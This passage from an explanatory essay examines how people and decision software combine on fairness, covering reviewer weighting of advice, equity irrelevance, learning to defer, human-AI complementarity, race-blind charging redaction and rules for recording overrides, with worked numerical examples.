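Part of the disagreement comes from what each study compares reviewers with. Suppose that reviewers end up somewhere between their own judgement and the software's:

final selection ratio = (1 − w) × reviewers' own ratio + w × software's ratio

Here w is the weight that reviewers give to the software. If reviewers would have treated both groups equally on their own, as in the experiment by Kyra Wilson and colleagues, any biased advice makes their choices less fair. If they are biased but the software is more biased, as at Jobindex, their choices will be fairer than the software's but less fair than if they had worked alone.

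The candidates whom Jobindex recruiters contacted from the list fit this pattern. Their ratio of 0.791 is what results from giving a weight of about one-fifth to the software's ratio of 0.710 and the rest to the recruiters' own ratio of 0.813. Only the later searches went beyond what the recruiters or the software did alone, and the lack of random assignment matters most for those searches.

The tasks also gave reviewers different reasons to disagree with the software. In *No Thoughts Just AI*, the qualified candidates were about equally good, so a recommendation to interview any one of them was reasonable. The bias lay in the pattern across recommendations, which a participant who saw only a few exercises could hardly detect. Accepting the recommendations was not, strictly speaking, automation bias, because no evidence about the individual candidates showed that a recommendation was wrong.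 Jobindex's candidates differed in how well they suited a job. If the software ranked poorly matched men above well-matched women, recruiters could correct some of its bias by looking for good matches, without thinking about gender.

The reviewers also had different information. The professionals in the Commission's experiment had only a short table of facts, while Jobindex recruiters could open a full CV and compare it with the job advertisement. The software also used the CVs, so the recruiters' advantage probably came from understanding them better rather than from having more data. Allegheny's screeners had a clearer advantage because they knew what the caller had said, which the score did not take into account.

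Hiding names may have helped at Jobindex by making it harder for recruiters to add their own gender bias. It would also have made it harder for them to favour women deliberately, so the improvement probably came from how they judged the CVs.

Of the differences between the studies, reviewers' effort is the hardest to assess. Participants in *No Thoughts Just AI* had less than a minute per résumé and had to choose from the five they were shown. Jobindex recruiters could reject the whole list and keep searching. When they worked without the list, the selection ratio rose from 0.687 among the candidates they saw to 0.813 among those they contacted, and Kaya and Bogers suggest that closer attention made their choices fairer. But the candidates who received more attention were also those who had looked most suitable, so the figures don't prove that extra time would reduce bias. A trial that randomly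 assigned recruiters more or less time could test this.

Even with more time, a reviewer could not see a pattern spread over thousands of decisions. The employer can look for one by comparing the recommendations with the reviewers' final choices for each group, which is closer to the institutional oversight Green wants. Gaudeul and colleagues likewise recommend regular monitoring of AI-assisted decisions, including overrides. Article 26 will require deployers to keep a system's automatic logs for at least six months. The 2026 amendment also lets them process sensitive data, such as ethnicity, when strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. Without such data, an employer may have to guess which group a person belongs to, as Jobindex did with gender.

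## Ways to divide a decision between people and software

At Jobindex, recruiters saw the software's recommendations and then chose candidates themselves. An office can also let software make predictions while officials set the policy, let it decide some cases and refer the rest to a person, or use it to hide information from the person who decides. Each design could make decisions fairer under certain conditions. Much of the evidence comes from mathematics or simulations, so it often shows what those conditions are but not how common they are in real offices.

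### Predict first, then set the policy

When a score disadvantages a group, developers often change the score by deleting an input or training the model under a fairness constraint. Rambachan, Kleinberg and colleagues (2020) argue against this in *An Economic Perspective on Algorithmic Fairness*. They consider an official who wants good outcomes and also wants to share them more equally between groups. Under their assumptions, this official should use the same predictor as someone who cares nothing about equality, and change only the rule that turns predictions into decisions. They call this result "equity irrelevance".

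In this invented example, a college has 60 scholarships and 100 applicants from each of two groups. Strong applicants have an 80% chance of graduating, and the others have 50%. Group A has 50 strong applicants and group B, whose schools were worse, has 10. The college wants to give each group half the scholarships.

| | Scholarships for group A | Scholarships for group B | Expected graduates |
|---|---|---|---|
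| Rank everyone by predicted chance | 50 | 10 | 48 |
| Same predictions, best 30 from each group | 30 | 30 | 42 |
| Delete the input that identifies strong applicants | 30 | 30 | 35 |

Deleting the input gives everyone the same score, so the college in effect picks at random. This produces the same split as changing the rule, but about seven fewer graduates, two of them in group B.

US employers can't follow this advice because the law forbids different cut-offs by race. pymetrics instead searched for a model with smaller gaps, which is legal, though wasteful according to the theory.

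The theory also assumes that the model predicts the right outcome. A lower cut-off for Black patients would have brought more of them into the hospital care programme, but the programme would still have selected the costliest patients instead of the sickest. Rambachan and colleagues use this case to show where their result does not apply. They add that cost may have been the right outcome for hospitals and insurers but the wrong one for society, in which case someone has to regulate those hospitals and insurers. In their model, a regulator who can inspect a firm's training data and procedure should let the firm use any input that helps predict the outcome.

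A model trained on data from biased human decisions can learn the opposite bias. Suppose that judges release Black defendants only if they seem exceptionally safe. Released Black defendants will then behave better than released white defendants, and a model that predicts misconduct can learn to rate Black defendants as safer. The more the judges discriminate against Black defendants, the more the model favours them. But the model that Arnold and colleagues tested in New York favoured white defendants. It had no data on race, so it could learn that released Black defendants behaved better only through proxies for race.

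### A score for a biased reader

If a score is calculated without sex or race, people who differ only in that respect get the same score. They may still get different decisions if the person reading the score knows their group. *On the Fairness of Machine-Assisted Human Decisions* (Gillis, McLaughlin and Spiess, 2021) studies a reviewer who wants to be accurate but overestimates the difference between two groups.

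Suppose someone has to predict how well applicants with a certain kind of résumé will do in a job, on a scale from 0 to 100. Past workers with that résumé averaged 62 in group A and 58 in group B, but she believes the averages are 70 and 50. If the software ignores group membership, it reports 60 for everyone. She already expected that overall average, so she has no reason to change her beliefs. She adds 10 points for applicants from group A and subtracts 10 for those from group B.

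If the software reports each group's average separately, she learns that she was wrong about both. How far she corrects herself depends on how strong the evidence is and how sure she was:

gap in her predictions = w × gap she believed in + (1 − w) × true gap, where w = σ² / (σ² + nτ²/2)

Here σ² is the variance of performance within a group, τ² measures how unsure she is about each group's average, and n is the number of past workers, half of them from each group. If σ² is 100, τ² is 25 and n is 32, then w is 0.2 and the gap is 0.2 × 20 + 0.8 × 4, or 7.2 points.

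| Gap between applicants with the same résumé | Score ignores the group | Score uses the group |
|---|---|---|
| Software decides | 0 points | 4 points |
| Reviewer decides after seeing the score | 20 points | 7.2 points |

Hiding the group from the software therefore produces the smallest gap if the software decides and the largest if the reviewer does.

Giving her the separate averages fails if she is certain of her beliefs, because τ² is then zero and no data will change them. It also fails if she prefers group A. If past managers underrated workers in group B, the separate averages would present that bias to her as fact. Discrimination law also often forbids using race in a score. The model leaves out other ways a score can help, such as by setting a default, which may partly explain why the racial gap narrowed in Allegheny County even though its tool did not use race.

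Gillis and colleagues tested the idea with 1,241 people, who guessed how others had done on a maths test. Participants saw each test-taker's sex, age and education, along with the average result of similar people. When that average combined men and women, participants guessed that men had done better overall, although women had actually done better. When they saw separate averages for men and women, the gap in their guesses disappeared.

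These results are preliminary and only partly fit the model. The women who took the test were less likely to have a degree, and participants misjudged how education and sex together related to test results. When the researchers compared men and women of similar age and education, participants with the combined averages already rated them about equally. The separate averages widened the gap in women's favour, although they also made the guesses more accurate.

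### Passing on the right cases

A model can decide the cases it is sure about and pass the others to a person. In the usual version, called rejection learning, the model treats every handover as equally costly, however well the person would handle that case. Madras, Pitassi and Zemel (2017), in *Predict Responsibly*, propose "learning to defer", which trains the model to take the person's strengths and weaknesses into account. In simplified form, the model minimises:

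total cost = sum over all cases of [(1 − s) × model's error + s × person's error] + α × unfairness

For each case, s is 1 if the model passes the case to a person and 0 if it decides. The person's mistakes on the cases passed on count against the model. Unfairness is the average of the between-group gaps in false positive rate and false negative rate, and α sets the weight of fairness relative to accuracy.

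For example, a model that detects skin cancer might classify melanomas without pigment with low confidence. Rejection learning would send these cases to a doctor. But if the doctor is even worse at recognising them, the model should still make the decision.

The same reasoning applies to a biased person. In this invented example, the model's predictions are equally uncertain for 100 cases from each of two groups, A and B. The reviewer has more information about the applicants than the model does, but is biased against group B.

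| Who decides | Error rate, group A | Error rate, group B | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model decides every case | 30% | 30% | 30% |
| Reviewer decides every case | 20% | 40% | 30% |
| Reviewer decides group A, model decides group B | 20% | 30% | 25% |

Dividing the cases produces the fewest errors and protects group B from the reviewer's bias, but it creates a 10-point gap in error rates that the model alone would not have. If we measure unfairness by this gap, the loss is 25 + 10α when the cases are divided and 30 when the model decides alone. An office that sets α above 0.5 should therefore let the model decide every case.

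Madras and colleagues tested the method on criminal justice and health insurance data, using a second model to simulate the person. They tried three versions of this simulated person: one accurate but indifferent to fairness, one strongly biased, and one unreliable about one subgroup. Learning to defer did better than rejection learning in each case. With the unreliable person, the best combination was more accurate than either the person or a model alone, because the cases the model left to the person were mostly ones the person handled well.

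However, the simulation gave the person an unrealistic advantage. In the criminal justice data, the extra information was whether the defendant had later reoffended violently, which no judge could know in advance. The tests show that the method can use a person's strengths, but they don't measure how large those strengths are in a real court.

An office that wanted to use the method would need to know how its reviewers decide each type of case and what the right decision was. The right decision is often unknown because of selective labels. Madras and colleagues suggest training the model on decisions from many people, since people share tendencies. But bail judges in the same city differed widely in how well they overruled the score, so a model trained on the average judge would pass some judges the wrong cases. Applicants might object if one group got a human decision and the other did not.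 The cases the software decided could also fall under the EU's restrictions on solely automated decisions.

### When a combination beats both

A person and an algorithm can achieve complementarity only if each is better at some cases. Donahue, Chouldechova and Kenthapadi (2022), in *Human-Algorithm Collaboration*, work out what else is necessary. They assume that, for each type of case:

combined error = w × person's error + (1 − w) × algorithm's error

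Here w is the weight the person gives to her own judgement, and it can differ between types of case. In their example, a doctor grades the severity of a disease with an algorithm's help. She sees equal numbers of two types of patient, which could be early-stage and late-stage. The table shows the average error in grades.

| | Doctor alone | Algorithm alone | Weight on the doctor | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
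| Early stage | 1.15 | 0.20 | 0.25 | 0.44 |
| Late stage | 0.35 | 0.80 | 0.75 | 0.46 |
| Average | 0.75 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.45 |

The combination beats the algorithm alone because the doctor relies mainly on the algorithm for early-stage patients and on herself for late-stage ones. If she gave both opinions equal weight for every patient, the average error would be 0.625. A constant weight can never produce complementarity. Varying the weights can't produce it either if the person or the algorithm is at least as good as the other on every type of case.

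When the algorithm is better on average, a rearranged form of the paper's condition gives the size of the gain:

gain over the algorithm = covariance of w with (algorithm's error − person's error) − average w × (person's average error − algorithm's average error)

The covariance, here 0.175, is larger when the doctor trusts herself more in the cases where the algorithm does relatively badly. The second term, 0.5 × 0.25 = 0.125, is the loss from listening to the doctor, who is less accurate on average. The gain is 0.175 − 0.125 = 0.05.

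The algorithm raises the average error for late-stage patients from 0.35 to 0.46, so they would have been better off with the doctor alone. Donahue and colleagues prove that a combination with complementarity cannot reduce errors for every type of case compared with the person alone. If it did, the algorithm would have to be better than the person on every type, and the person would have nothing to add. In their introduction, they make the stronger claim that at least one group must do worse. But if the doctor ignored the algorithm for late-stage patients, their error would stay at 0.35 and the overall average would fall to 0.39.

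The result matters for fairness only when the mix of case types differs between groups, such as racial groups or sexes. If every group had as many early-stage as late-stage patients, every group would gain on average. The assumption that the combined error lies between the doctor's and the algorithm's can also be wrong. In the Colorado child protection trial, the score may have helped teams understand a new allegation better, which could make a team with the score more accurate than either the team or the algorithm alone.

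Combining a person and an algorithm can improve average accuracy and still widen the gap between the best-served and worst-served types of case. In another of the paper's examples, the combination has the lowest average error, but its gap is 0.84, compared with 0.80 for the person alone and 0.83 for the algorithm alone.

Experiments suggest that complementarity, where people and AI together do better than either alone, is uncommon. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments published between 2020 and mid-2023. On average, people with AI did 0.64 standard deviations better than people alone, but 0.23 worse than the better of the two alone. The combination did 0.46 better than people alone when people were better than the AI, but 0.54 worse than the AI alone when the AI was better.

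One experiment in the analysis shows both patterns. It used the same design for two tasks, and the AI was right 73% of the time in each. People classified birds correctly 81% of the time on their own and 90% with the AI. They spotted fake hotel reviews 55% of the time on their own and 69% with the AI, so they would have done better to accept its answer every time. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task also know when to distrust advice about it. This agrees with the theory, in which more accurate judgments must get more weight.

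More capable AI has not changed the overall pattern. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) used AI agents to find and analyse 420 papers on generative AI, which writes text or makes images. People with AI did 0.53 standard deviations better than people alone. In the minority of comparisons that also tested the AI alone, the combination did 0.35 standard deviations worse than the better of people alone and AI alone. Results were better when people and AI handled different parts of a task, which happened in only three of the experiments in the 2024 analysis. This finding is exploratory, because the experiments that divided the task may have differed from the others in other ways. The researchers themselves checked only small samples of the agents' work.

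Both analyses measure performance, not fairness. A combination of people and software can do badly on one and well on the other, as Allegheny County's workers did when compared with the software's score.

### Hiding race from prosecutors

The reviewer in Gillis and colleagues' model could adjust for an applicant's group only because she knew it. Otherwise, she would have predicted 60 for everyone. California applies this idea to prosecutors, who read police reports before deciding whether to charge people.

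A 2022 California law has required "race-blind charging" across the state since January 2025. As Tambornino explains in *Justice without Sight?*, a prosecutor who doesn't know the case first reads documents without racial identifiers and decides whether to charge. A second review then uses the complete file. Offices may exclude some crimes, such as homicides and hate crimes, but must publish the list and their reasons.

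The Computational Policy Lab tested redaction software on thousands of cases in San Francisco and Yolo County before the law took effect. The software's successor, bc2, uses a language model to replace names, racial descriptions and other clues with neutral labels. Half of California's 58 counties reported using it, and it prepared at least 119,030 cases for race-blind review in 2025.

Walia, Nudell and Chohlas-Wood (2026), in *Algorithm Validation as a Policy Audit*, tested bc2, which they had developed, on 1,067 police reports from around the United States. In 3.3% of reports, it missed something that the law requires it to remove. The software also removes locations, which the law does not require. If missed locations are included, it missed something in 6.7% of reports, down from 30% before the researchers corrected faults they had found in testing. For example, the earlier version had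 sometimes left in "W/F", an abbreviation for a white woman. The improvement may be slightly overstated, because the researchers used the same reports to find the faults and to measure the result.

Even perfect redaction leaves clues about a person's race. The researchers had a language model rate the clues in 1,445 reports, then used the ratings to predict whether the arrested person was white. The table shows how often the predictions would correctly identify which of two people from the same county was white, when only one was. Guessing would be right 50% of the time. The figures for redacted reports assume that the software missed nothing.

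| What the reader can see | Correct rankings |
|---|---|
| The complete report | 82% |
| The report after the redactions the law requires | 70% |
| The report after bc2's additional redactions | 63% |
| Only the county's population, the alleged offence and basic features of the report | 53% |

By this measure, bc2's additional redactions remove about 43% of the avoidable clues that the law leaves in. The researchers recommend that California require removing locations and more physical descriptions. An experienced prosecutor may be better or worse than a language model at guessing a suspect's race, so the percentages are only a rough guide to what happens in a prosecutor's office.

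They also don't show whether charging has become fairer. Earlier research on racial bias in charging has had mixed results, so some offices may have had little bias to remove. Walia and colleagues wrote in September 2026 that they had recently finished a randomised trial of the effect on charging decisions, but they did not report its results.

Blinding could also backfire. Tambornino describes research by Hannah Shaffer on 336,000 cases in North Carolina. Prosecutors who attributed racial disparities to bias had lower imprisonment rates for Black defendants with criminal records than for white defendants who looked similar on paper. Some of these prosecutors may have been compensating for unequal policing, which they couldn't do without knowing a defendant's race. The French trial of anonymous résumés raised the same problem. Walia and colleagues add that where most suspects come from a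 disadvantaged group, a biased prosecutor might assume they all do and treat them all more harshly.

### Rules for overrides

The California procedure also leaves a record of what prosecutors thought before and after they saw the complete file. Under the text of the law on Counsel Stack, an office must document and explain any change between charging and not charging, and must generally disclose the change and the explanation on request once the case is over. These records can show whether prosecutors who see the complete file switch to charging more often when the suspect is Black.

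An office could use a risk score in the same way, by having caseworkers record a decision before they see the score and a final decision afterwards. If they first choose to investigate 20% of each group, and then 20% of group A and 30% of group B, the score has probably introduced a bias. If they start at 20% and 30% and end at 20% and 22%, it has probably reduced one. An office that records only final decisions cannot tell which of these happened. The early decisions would also show which cases people handle well without help, and a model needs that information to pass the right cases to them.

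Having people decide before they see a score takes time, and they may become attached to their first answer and ignore a correct score. Deciding first could also remove some of a score's benefit if the score works by helping people interpret a case, as it may have done in Colorado.

Requiring a reason for an override may do little if a couple of words are enough, as in Kentucky. But a strict requirement makes it easier to accept a biased recommendation than to reject it. California's rule is more balanced, since prosecutors must explain a change in either direction. An office that uses a risk score could similarly ask caseworkers to explain why they accepted the recommendation in a random sample of cases.

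Only about a tenth of the bail judges in Angelova and colleagues' study improved on the score. A court might want to let only those judges overrule it, but each judge's record is too short to identify them. The 62 judges decided about 610 cases each. On average, a judge released about 49 people whom the software had recommended detaining, and the court could see the results of only these overrides. If 30% of those 49 people committed misconduct, the margin of error would be about 13 percentage points either way. The court would have even fewer cases for checking whether a judge's overrides were equally sound for Black and white defendants.

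A welfare office could get better evidence by including applications that caseworkers had cleared against the software's advice in its random checks, though this would lead to some needless investigations. A rule that supervisors must approve overrides, like the one Allegheny County has for high-risk families, doesn't require estimating anyone's skill.
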